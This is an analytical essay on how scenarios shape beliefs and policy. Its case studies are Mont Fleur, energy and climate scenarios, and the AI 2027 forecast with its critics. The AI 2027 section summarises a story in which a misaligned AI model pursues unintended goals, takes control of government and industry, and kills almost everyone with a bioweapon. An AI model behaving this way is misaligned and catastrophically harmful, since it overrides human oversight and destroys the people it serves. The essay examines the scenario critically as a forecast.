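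How closely the action fits the story probably matters too. The Dutch stories argued for nuclear power, and readers could immediately pay towards a nuclear plant. Banerjee and Momsen's texts did not mention carbon offsets, and the letters from 2050 came with a choice about planting trees. A town that wants its scenario of the failing river to change behaviour might do well to end it with a specific action residents can take on water.

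Longer exposure might explain why the Palawan and Harvard studies found changes in intentions or beliefs after a few hours or less. But neither had a control group, and the randomised experiments mostly used texts that take a few minutes to read, so the effect of longer exposure is hard to separate from differences in the quality of evidence. Taking an active part may also matter. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a study in 63 countries in which writing letters to future generations was among the most effective ways to increase support for climate policy. Writing a letter takes more effort than reading a story and lets people choose reasons they find convincing.

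Laboratory conditions probably make stories look more powerful than they are. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people can ignore the story or do something else at the same time, as they can with most scenarios. The field estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

How long the effects last is uncertain. In Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis, studies that measured the effect more than a day later found an average of 0.20 standard deviations, not significantly less than the 0.27 in studies that measured it immediately. But different studies used different stories, and almost all the studies that followed the same people over time found that the effect declined. The Dutch, Palawan and Harvard studies measured only what people thought or did soon afterwards, whereas a council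 may vote on its reservoir months after a workshop. However, Banerjee and Momsen cite an experiment by Diamond and Urbanski in which negative news articles raised concern about climate change for eight weeks. Positive articles also raised it, but that increase did not persist.

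## Case studies: the Mont Fleur scenarios, energy planning and climate assessment

Most experiments on stories use short texts and measure the response within hours, but politicians, companies and scientists may argue over a scenario for years, with money or power at stake. A case study can show who wrote the scenario, who repeated it and what they tried to justify with it, but not what would have happened without it.

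### Mont Fleur: four stories about a new South Africa

In 1991 South Africa was between two political systems. The white government had released Nelson Mandela and legalised his party, the African National Congress (ANC), in February 1990, but the first election open to all races was not held until April 1994. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise yet another conference on the economy, but instead brought together 22 politicians, activists, academics, trade unionists and business people to write scenarios for 1992 to 2002. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2019) reprints the scenarios with an introduction by Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell who led the discussions.

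The team met three times between September 1991 and March 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. It started with 30 possible stories, including one in which the Chinese Red Army helped liberate the country, and discarded those that seemed implausible or inconsistent. The four it kept depend on three questions: whether negotiations produce a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable.

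- **Ostrich** (no settlement): the white government hardens its position and negotiations break down. Resistance, repression and economic decline eventually force everyone back to the table, in worse conditions than before.
- **Lame Duck** (a slow transition): vetoes and temporary guarantees tie the hands of a coalition government. It can agree only on weak policies, and investors wait to see what comes next.
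- **Icarus** (unsustainable policies): an elected government spends massively to make up for apartheid. Growth is spectacular for a year or two. Then inflation and debt bring collapse, probably followed by authoritarian rule, and the poor end up worse off.
- **Flight of the Flamingos** (yes to all three questions): the government spends carefully, and growth starts slowly but averages nearly 5 percent a year.

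In the last story, the income of the poorer classes grows by 6 to 9 percent a year and that of the richer groups by 1 to 3 percent. Over ten years, this would raise the income of the poor by 79 to 137 percent and that of the rich by 10 to 34 percent, so everybody would gain and inequality would fall.

The team spread the stories widely. The University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) announced a press launch at Johannesburg's airport on 27 August. A national newspaper carried a 14-page supplement, and a 30-minute video combined cartoons with talks by team members. The team also presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the leaders of the ANC. Kahane reports a church sermon about Flamingos, a discussion of Lame Duck on a rural radio phone-in, and President F.W. de Klerk's reply, "I am not an Ostrich".

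The names made it easy to express fear or hope about an abstract policy, and events made one of the stories, Ostrich, more believable. The team wrote it ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly backed negotiations, when most observers expected an interim government within months. The team thought most audiences would have rejected the story then. By the launch, negotiations had run into trouble and readers could recognise parts of Ostrich in the news.

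Kahane writes that the core of a scenario discussion has room only for facts and logic, not values. The third question, whether the government's policies are sustainable, shows how hard this is. If an unsustainable policy is one a government cannot keep up, answering "no" leads to failure by definition. South Africans disagreed about how much a government could spend before its policies became unsustainable, and the team admitted that it did not know where that limit lay. None of the four stories includes a government that spends heavily and succeeds.

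None of the Mont Fleur stories describes a government that spends carefully but fails to achieve the growth it expects, although something like this did happen. In 1996 the ANC government adopted a programme of fiscal restraint called Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR), whose models predicted 6 percent growth and 400,000 new jobs a year by the end of the decade. In *Social Contract Scenarios*, the left-wing political economist Patrick Bond reports that growth slowed markedly and that the economy entered a recession in late 1998.

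The project also left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the ANC, and Kahane regrets this. Participants could support Flamingos for different reasons, because they "agreed to differ" about where the birds would land. Some expected a more radical left-wing programme to follow, and others a freer market. Because the story stopped in 2002, it could suit both worldviews.

### Did Mont Fleur change economic policy?

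According to Reos Partners, a consultancy that Kahane helped found, Mont Fleur helped change the ANC's economic thinking and "avert an economic disaster". The ANC's economic policy did change. Mandela promised widespread nationalisation when he left prison, but six years later his government adopted GEAR. Two members of the Mont Fleur team also took powerful economic posts, Trevor Manuel as finance minister and Tito Mboweni as governor of the central bank.

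Mboweni and Manuel both used the scenarios to explain themselves. A post on the South African blog site Thought Leader quotes Mboweni's 1999 inaugural address, in which he assured listeners that "we are not Icarus". It also quotes Manuel, who said that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to GEAR but that a fair amount went back to the scenarios, and that he had "internalised" the four stories. This is good evidence that Manuel remembered the stories but weaker evidence that they changed his mind, because he was looking back years later, and a minister who wants to limit spending has an obvious reason to cite a story in which spending ends in disaster.

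Some of the influence may have come from ordinary economic data. After the team presented its scenarios to several ministers in 1992, one of them, Derek Keys, offered to show some slides about the economy that he had in his car. The slides showed that the country was much poorer than the team had believed. Manuel discussed them with Mandela, who told a newspaper in September that negotiations had to resume before the economy was beyond repair. Manuel called the conversation with Keys "profound" because it helped the team understand the danger of Icarus. The story may have made the figures easier to interpret, but they could have been alarming without it. Mandela's remark was also about the pace of negotiations, not about how much a future government should spend.

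Timing is a bigger problem for the claim. Bond dates the shift among the ANC's economic planners to 1990, when Manuel took over their department. The historian Bill Freund finds that ANC documents from before 1990 already showed a willingness to take a moderate economic line. Senior businessmen had met ANC leaders in Zambia in the mid-1980s, and Mboweni had attended a meeting in Switzerland with finance ministry officials in 1989. Le Roux may therefore have invited people who were already changing their minds. The change was also incomplete when Mont Fleur ended. In November 1993 the ANC's executive committee overruled its own economic planners, who had supported an independent central bank.

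Many others also warned the ANC about heavy spending. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes several similar projects, beginning with the "High Road" and "Low Road" that Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, made famous in 1986. Scenarios sponsored by the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual called populism "the worst option of all". Most of the 15 economists who later drafted GEAR came from institutions such as the World Bank and the central bank. Because so many influences pushed in the same direction, a history of the Mont Fleur scenarios alone cannot isolate the effect they had.

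The project's critics agree with its admirers that such exercises were influential. Bond calls Mont Fleur "a contest rigged from the start" and argues that its real target was the ANC's principle of growth through redistribution. He thinks scenario planning was "remarkably successful" at taming once-radical experts. Africa Is a Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) similarly describes scenario planning as a way to bring the ANC round to dominant economic ideas. This agreement is some evidence of influence, but each side has a reason to exaggerate. Consultants have a method to sell, and the left may find it easier to blame elite persuasion than to accept that it lost the argument for its programme.

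Bond also maintains that nobody took the Flamingos seriously. If he is right, the fear of Icarus had more influence than the hope of the Flamingos. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that Mont Fleur gave politicians who were already moving towards restraint a vivid way to justify it to their supporters. To show that it did more, a historian would need records of what the participants believed before September 1991, and of how the views of similar ANC economists who were not invited changed afterwards.

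### Energy scenarios and the people who publish them

Energy scenarios rely much more on numbers, but Göke and colleagues argue that these scenarios persuade through their stories and their authors' standing as well as their model results. Interviews in Switzerland suggest that the authors' standing can matter more than the model's quality.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power. Researchers could soon choose between eight studies of the country's energy future, whose publishers included the government, the electricity industry, universities and Greenpeace. Lukas Braunreiter and Yann Blumer asked 16 energy researchers to sort eight cards, one for each study, according to whether they did not know the study, had read at least part of it, or had used it in their work. Braunreiter's doctoral thesis, *Contested Futures* (2020), reprints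 the results.

Twelve of the 16 had consulted at least four studies, so most knew they had a choice. Yet 14 had used the government's study, *Energy Perspectives*, and ten of these had used no other. The study's quality had little to do with this. Many complained that its model was unpublished, that the modellers would not answer questions, or that the data were hard to find in its 900 pages. Several thought Greenpeace's study, which the German Aerospace Center had modelled, was sophisticated and transparent, but they avoided citing it in case they seemed biased. "It would just not look serious," one explained. Another said that with the government's figures, which a private consulting company had produced, "people usually don't ask any further questions".

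These researchers expected their readers to distrust Greenpeace's scenario, though they did not distrust it themselves. A scenario could therefore go uncited even if everyone in a field privately thought it sound, as long as each believed that the others did not.

Another, better reason to prefer the official study was that Switzerland's energy strategy was based on it, and research meant to inform that strategy is more useful if it starts from the same assumptions. The interviews don't show how much of the preference came from this practical reason and how much from deference to the government. Braunreiter and Blumer also relied on interviewees' own accounts of which scenarios they used, and they warn that few countries have an official scenario as dominant as Switzerland's.

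Nine of the researchers mainly took data from the studies, such as population or heated floor space, for their own calculations. Another six cited the results to show that their field would matter in future. Many of these six could not judge the models and relied on summaries and the publisher's reputation. One wanted to know the standard deviation and the most likely range, although the scenarios came without probabilities.

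*Energy Perspectives* contains three scenarios, but the interviewees who used it always chose the one behind the government's strategy. Braunreiter and Blumer warn that repeated use of one source can create an impression of certainty. Energy scenarios built with computer models rarely describe how people will live or whether they will accept the new technology. Scenarios in a set also tend to share their main assumptions, so readers of the Swiss studies could more easily compare ways of replacing nuclear power than question the phase-out, which voters approved in 2017.

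Companies choose scenarios partly to suit their interests. Braunreiter also reports in the thesis that fossil fuel companies develop and promote scenarios that show a future they want. In public they presented carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, as crucial to limiting climate change, but the people he interviewed were pessimistic about it. Electricity and gas utilities tended to refer to scenarios of gradual rather than radical change. But they cared more about having a variety of scenarios from different sources, which is some evidence that users do not only look for scenarios that confirm their views.

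The same values can support opposite energy futures. Göke and colleagues note that people have used national independence and new jobs as arguments for both fossil fuels and renewable energy. Some promote renewables as a source of economic growth, and others as part of a world that no longer needs growth. An appeal to a popular value may therefore make a scenario seem credible without giving readers a reason to prefer it to its rivals.

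A comparison between countries can sometimes substitute for knowing what would have happened without a scenario. The analysis that attributes the success of West German anti-nuclear scenarios to official growth forecasts also covers France, where similar efforts failed. It attributes that failure to the French scenarios' rigid assumptions about energy consumption. The comparison is better evidence than one country could provide, but the two countries differed in many other ways that affected nuclear power.

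An influential scenario can also be wrong for years. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* underestimated how much solar power would be added for a decade, although it kept revising its estimates upwards. Göke and colleagues suggest that higher projections could have encouraged more investment and made solar power grow faster. That is plausible, but to measure the effect we would need to know what investors would have done after reading a different report.

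### ALARM: three beliefs about markets, nature and the state

ALARM, a European research project on threats to biodiversity, produced three main scenarios. Growth Applied Strategy (GRAS) describes a Europe that pursues growth and free trade. Business As Might Be Usual (BAMBU) follows the policies the European Union has adopted or is likely to adopt. For Sustainable European Development Goal (SEDG), the planners started from social and environmental goals and worked backwards to the policies that would achieve them. In *Behind the Scenarios*, Joachim Spangenberg, who helped develop the scenarios, compares the beliefs behind them.

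| | GRAS | BAMBU | SEDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | If the economy works properly, social and environmental problems will solve themselves | Markets deliver innovation, within some environmental standards | Justice, health and the environment take priority over growth |
| Nature | A form of capital that other capital can replace; damage is reversible | Partly irreplaceable, so the most critical parts need protection | A limited system that changes irreversibly; permanent growth is impossible |
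| The state | Deregulates, repairs some damage and plays a minimal part in social security | Shares social security with the market and enforces existing rules | Prevents damage, redistributes income and plays a central part in social security |

Someone who thinks that other forms of capital can replace nature will probably regard SEDG as needlessly expensive, and someone who considers damage to nature irreversible will regard GRAS as reckless. Spangenberg's hypothesis is that decision makers find a scenario credible, and give it their full attention, only if they share its worldview. *Behind the Scenarios* does not test this quantitatively. Its comparison establishes that the scenarios rest on incompatible beliefs, as the hypothesis requires, but not that these beliefs decide which scenario a minister takes seriously. Costs, voters or the scenario writers' reputation could also influence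 the minister.

Spangenberg uses survey data on what Europeans want from the state. In the 15 countries that made up the European Union before 2004, about 9 percent wanted it only to protect incomes in cases such as illness and old age, which corresponds to GRAS. About 30 percent also wanted it to create jobs or reduce inequality, as in BAMBU. Another 57 percent went further and wanted legal control of salaries or a basic income. SEDG contains some elements of this view. The public may therefore be closer to SEDG than to GRAS on welfare, but the survey did not measure whether decision makers found the scenarios credible.

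His comparison reflects his own values. One of his tables describes relations between employers and workers as "exploitation" in GRAS and "partnership" in SEDG. Few supporters of free markets would recognise their worldview in this description, and they might reject GRAS because of the wording even if they liked its policies. Testing the hypothesis would require descriptions that each scenario's supporters accept as fair.

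The project found that GRAS was worst for biodiversity, that BAMBU would probably slow the losses but miss the European target of ending them by 2020, and that SEDG did better but still lost some species. This supports precautionary policies, though SEDG had an advantage because it was designed to meet environmental goals. All three storylines left out sudden change, so the team added three shocks: a collapse of the ocean circulation that warms Europe, a permanent quadrupling of energy prices, and an uncontrolled pandemic. In the pandemic scenario, which Spangenberg published in 2018, two years before Covid-19 reached Europe, the economy collapses if more than 20 percent of people leave their jobs to shelter in the countryside.

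### Five stories about society and the climate

Climate researchers needed shared stories so that a study of floods and a study of energy could assume the same world. The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how society might develop this century without new climate policies. They differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to cope with climate change.

| Pathway | Story | Cutting emissions | Coping with climate change |
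|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Countries cooperate, invest in health and education, and gradually consume fewer resources | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Past trends continue, with uneven progress between countries | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Nationalism and conflict turn countries inwards, and poor countries develop slowly | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, Inequality | A well-educated elite runs a high-tech economy while much of the world stays poor | Easier | Hard |
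| SSP5, Fossil-fueled Development | Markets, education and abundant fossil fuels make people rich quickly | Hard | Easier |

All five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) keep present economic and political arrangements, as Lauer and colleagues found when they counted environmental scenarios. The pathways still appeal to different worldviews. SSP5 would suit someone who trusts markets and technology, while SSP1 would suit someone who wants people to live within environmental limits.

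Modellers combine a story with an amount of heating. SSP5-8.5, for example, pairs the fifth story with greenhouse gases and other influences that add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. An older scenario, RCP8.5, has the same heating but does not use the SSP stories. SSP5-8.5 became the best-known worst case in climate research, yet people in its story are richer and better educated than in most of the others. A graph of temperature alone shows the frightening warming but leaves out this economic success.

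The storylines are also less closely tied to the amount of warming than the scenario labels suggest. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the storylines behind their new climate scenarios "illustrative" because many different societies could produce similar emissions.

### Was very high warming ever business as usual?

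Many studies and news reports treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", a phrase that can mean either a world that never adopts climate policies or one that continues with its current policies and trends. These two worlds became more different as governments adopted climate policies and renewable energy became cheaper, but the label made it easy to confuse them.

The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 to calling RCP8.5 business as usual. They wrote that it "was intended to explore an unlikely high-risk future", a passage that GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable* quotes. Defenders of the scenario replied that the world's total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to it. That is a reasonable argument for using it to study the next few decades, but a much weaker one for using it to study 2100, because high and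 low scenarios start from the same place and take time to separate. Scientists can also have good reasons to study an unlikely future, such as learning how ice sheets respond to extreme heat, without calling it business as usual.

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the scenario from the set that climate modellers will use for the next major IPCC report. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They acknowledged that plausibility is a subjective judgement and declined to give probabilities. But they defined a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, so plausibility still depends on probability. Two experts who agree on every trend could still disagree about which likelihoods are negligible.

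The decision quickly became a political story. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote President Donald Trump's claim that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, published in Eos, also quotes him as saying "GOOD RIDDANCE". A group of researchers made the decision, not the IPCC, and a scenario does not become a failed forecast because later events make it implausible. But anyone who presented RCP8.5 as the world's expected path was making a forecast, which now looks wrong.

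Other coverage of the same paper was less comforting. Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, points out that the scientists had also retired the best case. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C in preliminary estimates, and warming in the highest could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Readers who think scientists exaggerate and readers who fear governments have acted too late could each find a headline to confirm their view.

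The new scenarios also have important omissions. Climate models take so much computing time that the set of scenarios has to be small. Van Vuuren and colleagues also assume that climate change does not affect the societies in the scenarios, so that other researchers can calculate the damage separately. This assumption matters most in the highest-emissions scenario, where people keep burning fossil fuels through decades of severe warming without any harm to their economy. At the low end, most scenarios from models of this kind have assumed that people will remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Braunreiter warns that this may lead politicians to favour technologies that never work as well as the models assume.

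Alarming studies based on RCP8.5 may have helped make the scenario implausible by persuading some governments to act. Climate policy is one reason emissions are now unlikely to rise so high. But those governments might have acted anyway, in response to milder projections or because solar panels became cheap, and we cannot tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

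## Case study: AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts, and they credit him with "the fun parts of the story". Energy and climate scenarios often look decades ahead, but *AI 2027* places most of its main events within three years and gives many of them a month, so readers can already check some of it.

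### One beginning and two endings

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito or write code but often bungle the job. OpenBrain, the leading American company, uses its models to speed up its own research. By early 2026 it improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of an OpenBrain model, the numbers needed to run it. AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. By the end of 2027 AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task.

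That autumn the *New York Times* publishes leaked evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, AI gradually takes control of government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and humans survive.

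In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains why the scenario has two endings. The team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not find a political path to it that seemed realistic. In the version they published, humanity has only a few months and is lucky that this is enough.

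The AI 2027 website supports its scenario with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI's goals, the date of superhuman coding and the speed of AI progress after that. The project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts. This is a lot of review for a scenario, but the people who commented did not necessarily endorse it, and AI 2027 does not report how many of them found it likely.

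### What the story leaves out, and how it holds attention

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. Another invented company, DeepCent, represents DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The main cause of events is AI speeding up AI research, and the spying, protests, job losses and government decisions mostly follow from it.

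The two endings are identical until the committee's vote. Someone comparing them will naturally think about whether to slow down, and may not ask whether AI research could accelerate as much as both endings assume. The town council's four stories made the national subsidy easy to overlook in the same way.

AI 2027 has dated chapters with titles like "China Wakes Up" and gives readers decisions to worry about. China's spies can probably steal a model only once, so China's leaders must decide whether to "act now and steal Agent-1" or wait for a better model. The scenario describes the US president's feelings as well as his policy. He is "used to people sucking up to him only to betray him later", and begins to suspect the AIs of doing the same. A panel beside the text puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion and the power used by AI worldwide at 38 gigawatts. Beckert considers this combination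 of numbers and story very effective in economic forecasts.

### Reading it as science fiction

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario twice, once as a forecast and once as speculative fiction. Reading it as fiction need not be dismissive, because science fiction often takes its premise very seriously. A reader can therefore ask which premises the plot needs.

*AI 2027* depends on at least three premises. The first is that automated research produces superintelligence within about a year, without which there is no intelligence explosion. The second is that a lead of a few months becomes a decisive advantage. Otherwise, there is much less reason to race. The third, which the slowdown ending requires, is that researchers can make a superintelligence safe in the time they have. If they can't, both endings are disasters. Details such as the burrito order, the protests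 and the troubled president could change without affecting the outcome.

Steve Newman attacked the first premise in an essay summarised in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. *AI 2027* estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it, with research at some point running 250 times faster. Newman invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a slow part limits the whole. If 5 percent of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most 1/0.05 = 20 times, even if the rest takes no time. A speed-up of 250 times requires that part to be no more than 0.4 percent of the work.

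The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no human task slows them down, so the only serious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. He thinks much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computers over 100 times more useful. *Inference Magazine* is more doubtful, because researchers have to test ideas at several scales and some tests take weeks. It expects superhuman coders to make research between 1.2 and 3 times faster, compared with 5 times in the scenario. Greenblatt and the magazine therefore disagree about how far good judgement can replace experiments, and the scenario's plot does not help to settle this.

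### Vividness without probabilities

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He agrees that governments are unprepared for advanced AI and likes the idea of shaking people out of their passivity. But he calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots" and objects that it makes one nightmare vivid but gives no estimate of how likely each step is.

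To show how quickly the odds shrink, Marcus supposes that the AI 2027 scenario depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

The result is so low mainly because the calculation assumes that the developments are independent. Lifland points out that if AI quickly learned to do all coding, this would suggest that the later steps are easier too. Suppose the first development has a 5 percent chance, and each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1 percent, roughly 270 million times higher. Neither figure is a real estimate, and both cover only this particular sequence of events. AI could also escape human control without anybody stealing a model or leaking a memo.

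Marcus is more persuasive about the gap between the story and its appendix. The appendix gives three forecasts of when superhuman coding will arrive. All three allow for much later dates, possibly beyond 2050, and only one gives even odds of arrival by 2027. AI 2027 does warn in its main text that the forecasters' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. But the warning is in a note, and the story continues at a single speed. A reader absorbed in the fate of OpenBrain could easily finish with a much firmer idea of the date than the forecasters had.

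He also argues that such stories backfire by advertising the power of AI companies' products and giving American and Chinese hawks a reason to race. Both effects are plausible, but he offers no evidence that investors or officials behaved differently because of AI 2027.

### The model behind the date

Peter Johnson and a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, raised the most technical objections, which concern the forecast for superhuman coding. One method in that forecast extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon was doubling at regular intervals.

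Lifland gave 45 percent weight to such steady doubling and another 45 percent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the original model it took 10 percent less. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. An endless series of these doublings adds up to a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

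The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, whether 15 minutes of work or a billionth of a second. Johnson joked that the model would turn "a sloth with an abacus" into advanced AI within a few years.

The project admitted that it built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. It replied that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting faster doubling hold only for systems with some general skill. Lifland's main reason is that an AI better than the best humans at every task should be able to handle tasks of any length. He also thinks that going from a hundred-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Both are reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but neither shows when. Past data hardly help, because titotal found two curves that fit them about equally well,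 one reaching an infinite task length by 2030 and the other only a few months. Lifland says the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be the method's biggest limitation.

He accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. The team later built a new model. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

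These errors affected the story less than one might expect, because Kokotajlo chose its date by his own judgement when the team began writing in 2024. The timelines forecast came late, and moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken so much work that the team made few changes. Lifland describes this forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Correcting the model therefore did not refute the date, but the model also gave the date much less independent support than its graphs suggested. The forecast of computing power, by contrast, came early and directly shaped the plot.

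### Too smooth to be true

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms criticizes the scenario from the opposite side to Marcus. MIRI has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Harms agrees with *AI 2027* that this will probably happen soon. He admires the scenario but finds it "unrealistically smooth". Real projects run into wars, scandals and new laws, and a story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out such disruptions. He also thinks it is "very wrong" to treat one company as months ahead of the others.

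The project answers the first objection with a sound argument from probability. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance. Each is more likely not to happen, so a writer who always chooses the likelier option leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A story with no interruptions can therefore be the most likely single story, even though at least one interruption is more likely than none. Lifland concedes that the team probably should have included more wild events, though critics would then have attacked whichever ones it chose.

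Most such interruptions cause delay, so the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive (the mode) is earlier than the year by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived (the median). When the scenario appeared, 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031. The title did not show this distinction, and many readers thought the authors expected advanced AI in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the front page to correct the misunderstanding.

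In reply to critics, the project defended its choice of a single leading company by arguing that most industries have a technological leader, and that even a short lead would become a large gap in ability during an intelligence explosion. This defense relies on the explosion, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

### Coherence as evidence

Several critics suspect that readers believe the scenario because its story is coherent. Marcus thinks it relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. *Inference Magazine* describes the plot as "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen", meaning that the authors started with runaway AI progress and then looked for a path to it.

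AI 2027 says its authors did not aim for any particular ending. They wrote one period at a time, asked what would come next, and after reaching the end discarded the draft and started again. They argue that "painting the whole picture" makes them notice connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let others judge later who was right. This is a fair defence of writing scenarios, because a coherent story is some evidence that its authors have thought about how the parts interact, and vague predictions are harder to learn from.

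The coherence of AI 2027's story is weak evidence that it will come true, because other stories are just as coherent. When the project invited people to write alternatives, a writer called Yitzi imagined a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delaying the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The project replied, "yeah, this could happen". Choosing between the two stories requires evidence about markets, politics and AI research.

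The authors have also described their purpose in two ways. On the front page they wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and denied that the scenario was an exhortation. Lifland said in 2026 that they had also wanted to reach a wide audience, since a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. People can honestly hold both aims, but they sometimes conflict, because a thriller has to use a single date even when showing readers the whole range would be more accurate.

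### How the predictions have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what happened. AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the quantities they could measure, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. They had expected a score of 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

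AI 2027's authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent in the original grading, though they thought this a worse measure. The curve on their old graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was running at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Anyone who compared actual progress with the graph would have concluded that the model was much too optimistic about the speed of progress.

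As evidence came in, the forecasts moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports one of these changes. The forecasts in the table concern different milestones, so dates in different rows are not directly comparable. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for the best human researchers.

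| Date of forecast | Whose forecast | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything by 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same by 2030, and of an automated coder by 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of an automated coder by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
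| November 2026 | All authors of the update | A superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much, though they urge companies and governments to slow it.

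Their most important evidence was a METR study of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The result surprised them too, because less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

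The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80 percent share, AI's contribution would make progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. METR called the 80 percent a guess, and the public version of its study omits the detailed evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the explanation. The forecasters also used other methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but some of these also depended on Anthropic's own figures.

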